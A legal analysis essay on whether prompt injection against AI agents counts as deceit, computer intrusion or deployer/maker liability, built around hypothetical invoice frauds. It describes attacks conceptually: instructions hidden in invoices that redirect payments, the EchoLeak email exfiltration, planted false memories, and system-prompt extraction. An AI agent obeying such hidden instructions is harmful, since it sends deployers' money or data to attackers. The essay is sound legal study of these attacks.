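It did not matter whether any AI had read the text. The court does not use AI to review filings, and Spader accepted that the instructions had affected no ruling. He wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt" to mislead any tool that any reader might use, and those readers included the opposing lawyers. He allowed the case to continue but took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so future filings must be made on paper and in person.

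*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports how Elliott defended himself to the news site 404 Media. He argued that either the court had no AI system and nobody would ever find the instruction, or it had one and the audit would reveal it. His argument leaves out the outcome that worried Spader, in which an AI system obeys the instruction without disclosing it and a judge or lawyer relies on the result.

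The order supports the view that a message to a person's software is a message to that person, since Spader treated the text as a dishonest communication with the court and the other party. It would be less helpful to a business suing over a £900 payment, because a litigant owes a court a duty of candour that a stranger sending an invoice does not owe the recipient, and because Spader did not need to find reliance or loss. Bush and Gray apply similar reasoning to patents, where examiners use AI tools to search applications. They write that concealed text meant to steer those tools is "difficult to characterize as anything but an attempt to deceive".

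### What a command represents

A claim in deceit still faces a difficulty in variant A, because an order is neither true nor false. The claimant has to find the lie in what the order implies about who is giving it.

People can make false statements without asserting anything. In *R v Barnard* (1837), a man who was not a member of Oxford University wore a student's cap and gown to a bootmaker's shop in Oxford and got goods on credit. He also claimed to be a member, but the judge said that the clothes would have been enough. An order can mislead in the same way. If a fraudster telephones a clerk, imitates the owner's voice and orders a payment, the clerk is misled about who is speaking, even if every word is a command. Spader described prompt injection similarly, as an attempt to make a system treat an instruction "as though it had come from the system's operator".

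American courts have found implied falsehoods even in orders on a financial exchange. In *United States v Chanu* (2022), two traders had tried to move the price of precious metals futures by placing orders they intended to cancel. They argued that the orders were genuine offers that anyone could have accepted. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld their wire fraud convictions because the orders gave other traders a false picture of supply and demand.

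But an order does not always imply that the person giving it has the right to give it. A stranger who shouts "give me your wallet" does not claim to own it. In *Williams v United States* (1982), a man had deposited cheques without the funds to cover them. The US Supreme Court held that he had not made a false statement under the banking law in question, because a cheque is an instruction to a bank to pay and "is not a factual assertion at all". The English High Court reasoned similarly about demands for tax refunds in *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), holding that making a claim "is not by nature a representation" that the claim is sound. If a person can demand money without representing that it is due, they can presumably order a payment without representing that they are entitled to order it.

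Whether a hidden order contains a lie therefore depends on its wording and setting. Text that imitates the deployer's instructions or a message from the owner contains a false statement about its source. A false reason for the payment is also a lie, as when the website in Zscaler's tests presented a fee as a routine licence charge. A bare command in the middle of a document is much harder to call a lie. The agent may follow it simply because models tend to follow instructions, whoever wrote them. Under Seymour's test from *Renault*, the false impression about the order's source made a difference if the agent would have refused an order openly labelled as coming from a stranger. If the agent would have obeyed anyway, the fraudster had no false impression to exploit.

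Variant A as described contains another falsehood, because the fraudster sent a copy of the supplier's invoice as though it came from the supplier. That lie got the document in front of the agent, and a claimant could reasonably argue that it led to the payment. But this argument depends on the false sender. If the fraudster had put the same instruction in the description of a two-cent bank transfer sent under his own name, as the testers did at Bunq, he would not have lied about who sent it.

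One could also argue from Spader's premise about visible text that a clean-looking invoice falsely implies that it contains nothing else. That might mislead an owner who glanced at the page and let the agent continue, but the argument cannot help an owner who never looked.

Variants B and C need none of this, because each contains a plain false statement. The view that lying to the agent is lying to its principal is therefore strongest for the forged invoice and weakest for a bare hidden command. The forged invoice was the hardest case for the view that machines cannot be deceived. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, made a similar distinction in *SEC v Dorozhko* (2009), a civil case about a hacker who allegedly traded on stolen company results. It held that misrepresenting one's identity to get into a computer is plainly deceptive, but doubted whether exploiting a weakness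 in the computer's code is anything more than theft.

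## The view that tricking an agent is computer intrusion

On a third view, the wrong in the invoice cases is that an outsider took control of the business's software and used it to reach a bank account he was not allowed to access. This view compares the fraudster to a burglar, who breaks in whether he lies to a doorman or picks a lock. A prosecutor who takes this view does not have to prove that the hidden text in variant A contained a false statement or that a person believed it.

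The main American law against such intrusions is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which dates from the 1980s. It protects practically every computer connected to the internet, so it covers the business's computers and the bank's. Three of its offences might fit the invoice cases: obtaining information, access with intent to defraud, and sending a command that causes damage. The first two apply only if the offender accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded the access he had, a requirement that the third does not share.

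### Obtaining information

Under section (a)(2)(C), a prosecutor must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded authorised access, and thereby obtained information from a protected computer. The defendant need not have intended any harm. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney, 2024) points out that a well-meaning security researcher could therefore commit the offence. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute research done in good faith, but that is a policy it could change.

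The offence fits the £900 payment poorly, because the fraudster wants money and may never see anything stored on the business's computers. It fits data theft better. Bush and Gray describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single malicious email make the assistant send files and messages to an outsider without the user doing anything. Someone who exploited that flaw would clearly have obtained information, so the dispute would be about whether they had accessed anything by sending an email.

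### Gates up or down

The leading case on authorised access is *Van Buren v United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money in an FBI sting to look up a number plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed him to use the database only for police work. The Supreme Court held by six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to look up number plates and his reason for doing so made no difference.

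The Court called its test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and the same is true of each area within it, such as a file, folder or database. A bad motive does not turn permitted access into prohibited access. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too.

A business that publishes an email address for invoices allows anyone to send it email, but doesn't allow them to access its bank account. Legal writers disagree about whether a fraudster gains unauthorized access to that account when his email makes the business's AI agent pay.

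Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that prompt injection gets past a closed gate. Makers restrict what their models will produce, and Kilovaty likens a user who deliberately gets around those restrictions to a hacker who exploits a flaw to skip a login screen. He would also treat prompt injection like SQL injection, an attack on databases that Orin Kerr, a prominent scholar of computer crime law, considers "unauthorized and illegal".

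Kilovaty writes mainly about users who get a chatbot to produce something its maker forbids, such as malicious code or instructions for a bomb. The invoice fraudster is not the agent's user, and the agent is supposed to pay invoices. To apply Kilovaty's argument to variant A, a prosecutor would have to say that the gate is the agent's training to obey its owner and ignore orders in documents. Kerr distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump", and Kilovaty admits that this distinction is hard to apply to generative AI. A login screen rejects every wrong password, whereas a trained model rejects most such orders but obeys some, and nobody can say in advance which. A deployer could build a firmer gate outside the model, such as a program that blocks payments to any account not on an approved list, but the business in the example has not done so.

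Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* reaches the opposite conclusion about indirect injection. The injector "never passes through any gate", because he puts the instructions in his own content, which the agent was already allowed to read. The agent then uses its own valid credentials to pass each gate. On a strict reading of *Van Buren*, the attack succeeds without anyone exceeding their authorised access. Khanna considers this a gap in the law and wants Congress to extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases in which someone compels an authorised system to act outside its user's objectives.

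Khanna's argument seems too broad, because it would also excuse SQL injection. In that attack, someone types a command into a form that anyone may use, and the website's own program sends it to the database. The database accepts the command because the program has valid credentials, just as the operating system let Hardy's compiler write to the billing file. If SQL injection is still unauthorised, as Khanna accepts, the reason must be that the attacker, like the fraudster in variant A, chose what a program did with its credentials.

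Siva Kumar and colleagues show that the wording of *Van Buren* can support either side. Some passages suggest that a person exceeds authorised access only by entering a forbidden area. On that reading, someone who gets a model to reveal a secret is like a thief who speaks through a closed door and fools a person inside into telling him something. Other passages refer to obtaining information from an off-limits area, which a person might do without entering it. Siva Kumar and colleagues find a plausible case for liability when a user types the injection directly. They are more doubtful about indirect injection, in which a user's software fetches the text and the user does not intend the result.

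In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), Kerr proposed a test that doesn't depend on finding a gate. He argued that courts should decide what access is authorised by looking at shared expectations about the place, the means of entry and the context, as they do with physical trespass. People understand that they may use a letterbox to deliver letters, but not to reach through with a hooked wire and lift the keys from the hall table. Similarly, they may send invoices to an address for invoices, including mistaken ones, but not hidden instructions to the accounts software.

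This is probably the best argument for calling variant A an intrusion, since it does not require the agent's training to reliably block unauthorized access. Its weakness is that people have had little time to form expectations about what they may write to someone else's AI agent. Many of the website owners in Google's survey had put instructions to AI systems on their pages for harmless or merely pushy reasons, and a criminal court may be reluctant to convict someone for violating a norm that is still forming.

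### Access with intent to defraud

Section (a)(4) covers fraud committed through computer intrusion. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly accessed a protected computer without authorisation or exceeded authorised access, and intended to defraud. The access must also have furthered the fraud, and the defendant must have obtained something of value. The intention and the £900 are easy to prove in all three variants. The section's $5,000 threshold applies only when the defendant obtained nothing except the use of a computer.

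So the case again depends on access. Under the Act, a person exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information that they are not entitled to obtain or alter. In variant A, a prosecutor could argue that the fraudster was permitted to send an email and used that access to change the payee in the business's payment records.

However, the forged account number in variant C ends up in the same records. If that were enough for intrusion, every false invoice processed by a program would be a form of hacking, and the Court in *Van Buren* was wary of readings that turned ordinary computer use into a crime. The fraudster in variant C seems to have lied while using the inbox as any supplier would. Variant B looks even less like an intrusion, because the agent connected to the fraudster's directory and the fraudster only answered its query. The intrusion view is therefore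 most persuasive for the hidden command, where the view that the fraudster lied to the principal is weakest.

A cryptocurrency case suggests that prosecutors may not accept that limit. The Department of Justice's *Countering State-Sponsored and Other Cybercrime* reports that Shakeeb Ahmed, a former security engineer, was sentenced in April 2024 to three years in prison for taking more than $12 million from two cryptocurrency exchanges. His was the first conviction for hacking a smart contract, a program that holds and pays out cryptocurrency under fixed rules. In one attack, Ahmed gave the program false price data, which resembles variant B more than variant A. But he pleaded guilty to computer fraud, so no court had to decide whether giving false data to a program that anyone may use is unauthorised access.

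### Sending a command that causes damage

Under section (a)(5)(A), a prosecutor does not have to settle the argument about gates, but must prove that the defendant knowingly caused the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally caused damage, without authorisation, to a protected computer. Defendants have usually spread viruses or disrupted networks.

A hidden order to an AI agent is a command in the ordinary sense, and Siva Kumar and colleagues think it fits the statute's plain words. They cite a court that defined the statute's list of terms as "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something". A Boston judge suggested a narrower reading at a hearing about students who planned to give a talk on how to ride the subway for free. He said the terms might be technical ones, which could exclude plain English, but the case settled before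 he wrote an opinion. Siva Kumar and colleagues add that a defendant might raise a free speech defence to a charge based on English sentences, though that defence looks weak for an order to send someone else's money to a stranger.

They also see a problem with hidden text on a website, because the innocent user whose software fetches the page is arguably the one who transmits the command. The invoice fraudster mostly can't use that argument in his defence, because he emailed the text to the business himself.

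Damage is harder to prove. Under the Act, damage means harm to the soundness of data, programs or systems, or to people's ability to use them. A federal appeals court found enough damage in *Pulte Homes* (2011), where a union's campaign of calls and emails had made it harder for a company to use its own systems. Courts generally do not count the mere disclosure of confidential data as damage. After the payment in variant A, the agent is the same program as before and will probably process the next invoice correctly. A prosecutor could argue that the business's payment record is now false, but typing a lie into any online form also creates a false record. The same objection applies to the false information in variants B and C.

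The charge becomes more plausible if the injected instruction has a lasting effect. Bush and Gray mention demonstrations in which attackers planted false long-term memories in Google's Gemini and so influenced its later answers. If an instruction made the paying agent remember the fraudster's account as the supplier's, it would impair data that the agent uses every month. That is much closer to the system corruption that Siva Kumar and colleagues regard as damage.

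### Amazon v Perplexity

A court must also decide who accessed the computer when software did the work. A federal appeals court first considered this question for an AI agent in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional Assistant that can shop for users who are logged into their Amazon accounts. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not want such agents in its store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Act and a similar California law.

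On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Facebook v Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that kept using Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. In her view, a customer's permission was not enough once Amazon had refused permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order during the appeal and set it aside on 4 August.

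The appeals court noted that the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the judges took their definition of access from *Van Buren*, where it means entering a computer system or a part of one. The Act punishes "whoever" does so, and that word refers to people and organisations. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) quotes the court's view that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user had therefore accessed Amazon's computers using a tool, and Perplexity had not accessed them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

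The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with the Assistant.

The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It did not rule on contract or tort claims, and it said that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the result depended on how Perplexity had built its product, and that it might be different for an agent whose maker's servers contacted a website directly.

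Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity in it of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The ruling depends heavily on what those servers did, so the accusation could matter if Amazon proves it.

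### Who enters when the agent has been tricked

In *Amazon v Perplexity*, the Assistant did what its users wanted and nobody had tricked it, but the website's owner objected. In the invoice cases, the agent acts against its own user, and the court's reasoning gives an odd result. If the user is the one who accesses a computer through an agent, then the business accessed its own bank account, as it was entitled to. The fraudster only sent the agent instructions, which the court held is not in itself access.

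A prosecutor could reply that Perplexity's instructions carried out the user's request, whereas the fraudster's replaced it. The court's worry about ordinary users also does not apply, because convicting the fraudster would not put the business at risk. California's law helps the prosecutor even more, since it covers a person who knowingly and without permission causes a computer to be accessed.

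Federal law has a general rule with a similar effect. Criminal courts have long held that a person who uses an innocent agent to commit a crime is guilty of it himself. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and said it was medicine. The nurse put it aside, and the nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder although neither the nurse nor the boy had done anything criminal. The federal version, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence "if directly performed by him or another".

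The argument for applying this rule to variant A is simple. If the fraudster had logged into the business's bank account and sent himself £900, he would have accessed the bank's computer without authorisation and with intent to defraud. Instead, he caused the agent to do it. The rule covers causing an act and does not require a human to perform it, so it should not matter whether the agent is a tool or something more. Siva Kumar and colleagues considered a similar theory for poisoned training data, in which an innocent user becomes the attacker's "tool or conduit". They called it novel and doubted that courts would accept it, but section 2(b) gives the theory a firmer basis.

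People have also committed computer crimes through software that acted without further orders. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, cite Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld his conviction under the Act. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. That problem is serious when a company's model breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, but the invoice fraudster's intent is obvious. Unlike Morris, who wrote and released his own program, the fraudster redirected one that was already allowed into the bank's system.

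That difference gives the defence its best reply. The innocent-agent rule settles who is responsible for an act, but there must still be a criminal act. Suppose a thief persuades a child to bring the family silver out of the child's own house. The thief has stolen the silver through the child, but it would be strange to call him a burglar, because nobody entered the house as a trespasser. The business's agent was likewise entitled to enter the bank's system. The prosecutor must argue that its entry became unauthorised because the fraudster, who had no authority, caused it.

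If that is right, the same reasoning would apply to a human clerk who logs into the business's online bank and pays a forged invoice. The fraudster caused that login too, yet lawyers would ordinarily call the case fraud, not hacking. A prosecutor could avoid this result by limiting the argument to fraudsters who take over a program's operation, rather than those who give a person or program false information. Variant A would then be an intrusion, but variant C would not. However, section 2(b) does not draw that line, so a court would have to take it from the computer crime statute or from Kerr's trespass norms.

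### Britain and the Budapest Convention

British law makes the charge easier to bring. England had no hacking offence before 1990, so prosecutors charged two men with forgery after they used a British Telecom engineer's password to explore the Prestel information service. The House of Lords upheld their acquittal in 1988, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later.

Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the offender knows it. The intended access does not have to succeed. The Act's definition of access also includes using a program or altering data, so the offence does not require the fraudster to have "entered" anything. In variant A, the fraudster made the business's computer perform a function, intended to use its payment program, and knew that the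 business had not agreed to that use.

He might reply that the business had agreed to receive email. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager who had lost his job sent his former employer about five million emails. A lower court found no case to answer because an email server exists to receive email. The High Court disagreed because an owner's implied consent to receive email has limits and does not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. The judge compared this consent to a householder's consent to let people walk up the garden path. A court could apply the same reasoning to an invoice that carries a hidden command, without needing the American metaphor of gates.

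*Lennon* concerned section 3, which covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or the reliability of its data, or is reckless about doing so. An act includes causing an act, which reduces the need for a separate innocent-agent rule. Section 3 may also reach variant C. In *Zezev* (2002), an extradition case about an attack on the financial data company Bloomberg, the High Court held that making a computer record a message as coming from someone who did not send it affects the reliability of its data. A fraudster's invoice emailed in a supplier's name has much the same effect. Parliament has since rewritten section 3 but kept the reference to reliability. In variant B, the business's agent asked for the directory's answer, so the fraudster would argue that the business consented to receive it. The prosecution would reply that the business consented to hear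 from a genuine directory.

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that the United States and Britain have joined, treats these wrongs separately from hacking. It requires members to make certain conduct criminal, with some room for variation. Article 2 covers access to a computer without right. Article 7, on computer-related forgery, covers entering or altering data so that it becomes inauthentic, with the intention that others will act on it as authentic for legal purposes. It applies "regardless whether or not the data is directly readable and intelligible", so it fits the forged invoice in variant C whether or not a person ever sees it.

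Article 8, on computer-related fraud, is the closest fit for the lost £900. It covers a person who dishonestly seeks an economic benefit and causes someone else to lose property by entering or changing data, or by interfering with how a computer system works. The offender must act without right, but need not gain access to a system or deceive a human being. All three variants seem to fit, since the hidden command interferes with the agent's operation, and the false directory entry and the forged invoice are both inputs of data. The article resembles the German and Japanese computer fraud offences. It weakens the case for stretching the law on unauthorised access, because it shows that a legislature can punish the manipulation of a machine for money without treating it as either deception or intrusion.

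### Lawsuits and prosecutions

The American Act also lets victims sue, but a business that lost £900 would struggle. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the usual claim requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court connected "loss" with technological harm, such as the cost of repairing corrupted files. The stolen £900 might not count, though the cost of investigating how the agent went wrong probably would.

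The best-known civil suit over prompt injection is *OpenEvidence v Pathway Medical*, filed in a federal court in Massachusetts in February 2025. OpenEvidence runs an AI service that answers medical questions, and it accused Pathway, a competitor, of asking the service questions designed to reveal its confidential instructions. Bush and Gray discuss the pleadings under the name of Doximity, which bought Pathway later that year and which OpenEvidence has also sued. The defence argued that the instructions were not secret, because OpenEvidence had stated in its own complaint that any member of the public could easily get them by asking. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade secrets claim and amended its complaint to rely on unauthorised access and business torts. Bush and Gray report that the dispute is on hold pending mediation, so the court has not ruled on whether prompt injection is unauthorised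 access.

Even a ruling for OpenEvidence would not settle the invoice cases, because the alleged injector typed questions into the service himself, like the users in Kilovaty's examples, and did not trick an agent working for someone else.

No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone under the Act for planting instructions for another person's AI agent. The Connecticut order against Matthew Elliott was a penalty in his own civil case. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that it may be the first American court sanction for prompt injection. Cohen and colleagues report that an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the Act against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, including by "employing AI agents". The order creates no new offence, and a prosecutor who charged an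 invoice fraudster under the Act would still have to prove access or damage. Wire fraud requires neither, so it would usually be the safer charge for variants B and C.

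## The view that the agent's deployer or maker must answer

A business could persuade a court that the fraudster lied to it, stole from it and broke into its computer, and still never recover its £900. The fraudster may live abroad under a false name, and will probably have moved the money long before anyone identifies him. A fourth view is therefore that either the deployer, who gave the agent its powers, or the maker, who built it, should pay.

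In the basic invoice case, holding the deployer responsible changes nothing, because the deployer is also the victim. It bears the loss and still owes its supplier £900. The view matters more when someone other than the deployer loses money. An outside bookkeeping firm may be running the agent with a client's money. Or the hidden text may tell the agent to order a £900 laptop on credit from an honest shop, for delivery to the fraudster. The shop has sent the laptop and wants to be paid. It told no lies and could not have known that the agent was acting on a fraudster's invoice.

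### The argument for the deployer

The business chose to let software spend its money. It allowed the agent to pay bills below £1,000 without asking, when it could have set the limit at £100 or restricted the agent to known suppliers. It also saves a clerk's wages. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that a company that controls an algorithm and profits from its work should be liable for it as it would be for an employee.

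The deployer can object that it is a victim too. In *Lickbarrow v Mason* (1787), the English judge Ashhurst said that when one of two innocent people must suffer because of a third person's act, the loss should fall on the one who enabled the third person to cause it. On that principle, the business would have to pay the shop.

Later judges found the principle too broad. In *Farquharson v King* (1902), a clerk who could sign delivery orders for his employers' timber used a false name to sell some of it to innocent buyers. The employers had made the fraud possible by trusting him, but the House of Lords let them recover from the buyers because the employers had never led the buyers to think he could sell it. So the shop must show more than that the business gave an agent dangerous powers. It must connect the order to something the business did, usually through the rules on authority.

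### Authority

Authority is an agent's power to change the principal's legal position, for example by making a contract. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) distinguishes two main kinds. An agent has actual authority to do something if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants him to do it. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. If a company makes someone its purchasing manager and privately forbids her to buy laptops, a shop that knows her title but not the ban can hold the company to her laptop order.

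Actual authority is hard to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes, which brings back the dispute about whether machines have beliefs. More basically, agency requires the agent's consent, which a program cannot give. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the *Restatement*'s definition, under which one person agrees that another shall act for them and the other "manifests assent or otherwise consents so to act". The *Restatement*'s drafters concluded that a program cannot be an agent in law, and described programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody expected, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

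Treating an AI agent as a tool tends to hurt the deployer in practice, even though it means he has no legal agent to be responsible for. An employer can sometimes escape a contract by showing that a clerk exceeded his authority and that the other side had no reason to believe the clerk had that authority. Someone who uses a tool can't make this argument, because the tool's act counts as his own. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), favoured treating programs as legal agents, which would let users avoid some contracts their programs had no authority to make.

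Apparent authority is easier to apply to software because it depends on what the outsider believes. A shop that has filled a business's automated orders for a year, and been paid each time, can reasonably believe the next one is genuine. The fraudster cannot make the same argument, because he knows the business did not want the order.

### Bockhorst and Moffatt

Courts have held companies to what their computers did without first deciding whether a computer can be an agent. An early example is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit decided in 1972. Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed when, at about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October 1969, he had an accident in which a pedestrian died. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The local agent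 forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. Without either detail, State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the accident.

State Farm argued that a computer had reinstated the policy and that the company had never chosen to cover the accident. The court wrote that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held State Farm to the policy because its own staff had failed to give the computer the right information.

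But Bockhorst had not concealed anything. The court distinguished an earlier Kansas case in which a customer had hidden an injury from his insurer, which made the contract void. It also stressed that several State Farm employees knew about the accident before the policy went out, so the decision depends partly on the rules about a company's knowledge. *Bockhorst* therefore supports the honest shop much more than it would support a fraudster trying to enforce a bargain he had tricked a computer into making.

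The better-known modern case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

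Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, said this amounted to arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and that wording is often attributed to the airline itself. He called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, which included the chatbot.

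*Moffatt* doesn't make a deployer liable for everything its software does. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. Nobody had tampered with the chatbot. If an outsider had planted a false refund policy in material the chatbot read, the tribunal would have had to decide what the airline should have done to prevent that.

### Contracts made by software

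Legislation supports the shop's claim more directly. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two parties can make a contract through their programs even if no person reviewed what the programs did. The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its drafters regarded it as a tool whose user should generally answer for the results. They thought programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

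The Act's rule on errors protects people who deal with an agent, rather than the agent's deployer. Under the Illinois version, the General Assembly's *815 ILCS 333/10*, an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes undo the transaction. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page might qualify, if she reports the mistake promptly and returns the goods. A business whose own agent has ordered an unwanted laptop has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom helps if the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. The Act also doesn't decide whether the £900 bank payment was authorised, because it leaves electronic fund transfers to other law.

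A more recent set of rules is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for countries that want to enact it (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited, which are roughly the reasons for holding the deployer responsible. The article settles only whose action it was and leaves the legal consequences to other rules.

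Article 8, which countries may leave out, protects the deployer in limited cases. The other party cannot rely on an action by the agent if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it. The guide says the article covers outputs affected by "third-party interference", so it could apply to an injected instruction.

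The honest shop would usually still win, because an order for one laptop gives it no reason for suspicion, though an order for 500 laptops from a two-person business might. If the seller is the fraudster himself, he knows that the business did not expect the order. A court should reject the argument that everyone now knows about prompt injection, so a business that lets an agent read strangers' emails and spend money should expect to be tricked. Article 8 is about the particular action, and a business can know that fraud exists without expecting a particular fraudulent order.

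California has barred a different defence in cases where AI harms someone. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* sets it out, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule, introduced as bill AB 316, took effect in January 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant was known to have succeeded with this defence, and cites Air Canada as one that had tried.

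The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that AB 316 might prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text says that defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The bill therefore does little for the victim of a tricked agent, because the deployer and the maker can still blame the fraudster even though they cannot blame the agent.

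### The argument for the maker

A small business can't retrain a language model, and its owner may never have heard of prompt injection. The maker has known about the weakness for years, sees attacks on many customers, and can protect all of them with one improvement. Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. If the maker never pays for successful attacks, it has less reason to spend money preventing them.

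This argument is strongest in variant A, where the invoice contains a hidden order. A human clerk would have paid the right account, so the business lost its money because of a weakness in the product. In variant C, a careful clerk might have believed the forged invoice too, and it is hard to see why the maker should guarantee that its agent will do better. In variant B, the strength of the argument depends on who chose the fake directory. The maker had a chance to check the directory if it built it into the product, but may never have known about it if the business found it online and connected the agent to it.

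But Calabresi's test can also count against the business. A list of approved bank accounts would have stopped all three frauds if the fraudster could not change the list. The business knows better than the maker whom it normally pays. The cheapest precaution may be one that the maker should build into the product and the business should switch on.

### Negligence and the Taskforce statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and academics, has given the fullest account of how these arguments fare in English law. In July 2026 it published a legal statement on harm that AI causes without anyone on the AI's side intending it. It concluded that English law can deal with such harm under existing principles, mainly contract and negligence. The statement does not bind courts, but Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, notes that courts and practitioners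 have widely cited the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

The Taskforce holds that a deployer is not vicariously liable for what an AI system does, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. An employer is vicariously liable for some wrongs of its employees, even if it did nothing wrong itself, but the Taskforce reasons that this requires another legal person who committed the wrong, and an AI system is not a person. Applying Diamantis's comparison with an employee in England would therefore require a change in the law. The exception is a duty that the law does not let anyone delegate, such as a hospital's duty to keep its patients safe. A hospital may be liable for a faulty AI tool even if it took every reasonable precaution. Paying a client's invoices is unlikely to involve such a duty.

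Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and foreseeable loss caused by that failure. The bookkeeping firm clearly owes its client such a duty. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks that a professional who fails to check that an AI system suits the task, or to oversee its output, is likely to be negligent. That view would count against a firm whose service is to have an agent pay bills without supervision, though much would depend on what precautions were reasonable for payments of this size.

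A maker's legal position depends on what it sells. The Taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow application may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard to detect and harmful. An invoice-paying product seems to meet that description, because the money leaves before anyone can detect the error. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. That protects a company whose model ends up paying invoices in an improvised setup, but it should give much less protection to a company that advertises its model for agents that handle payments.

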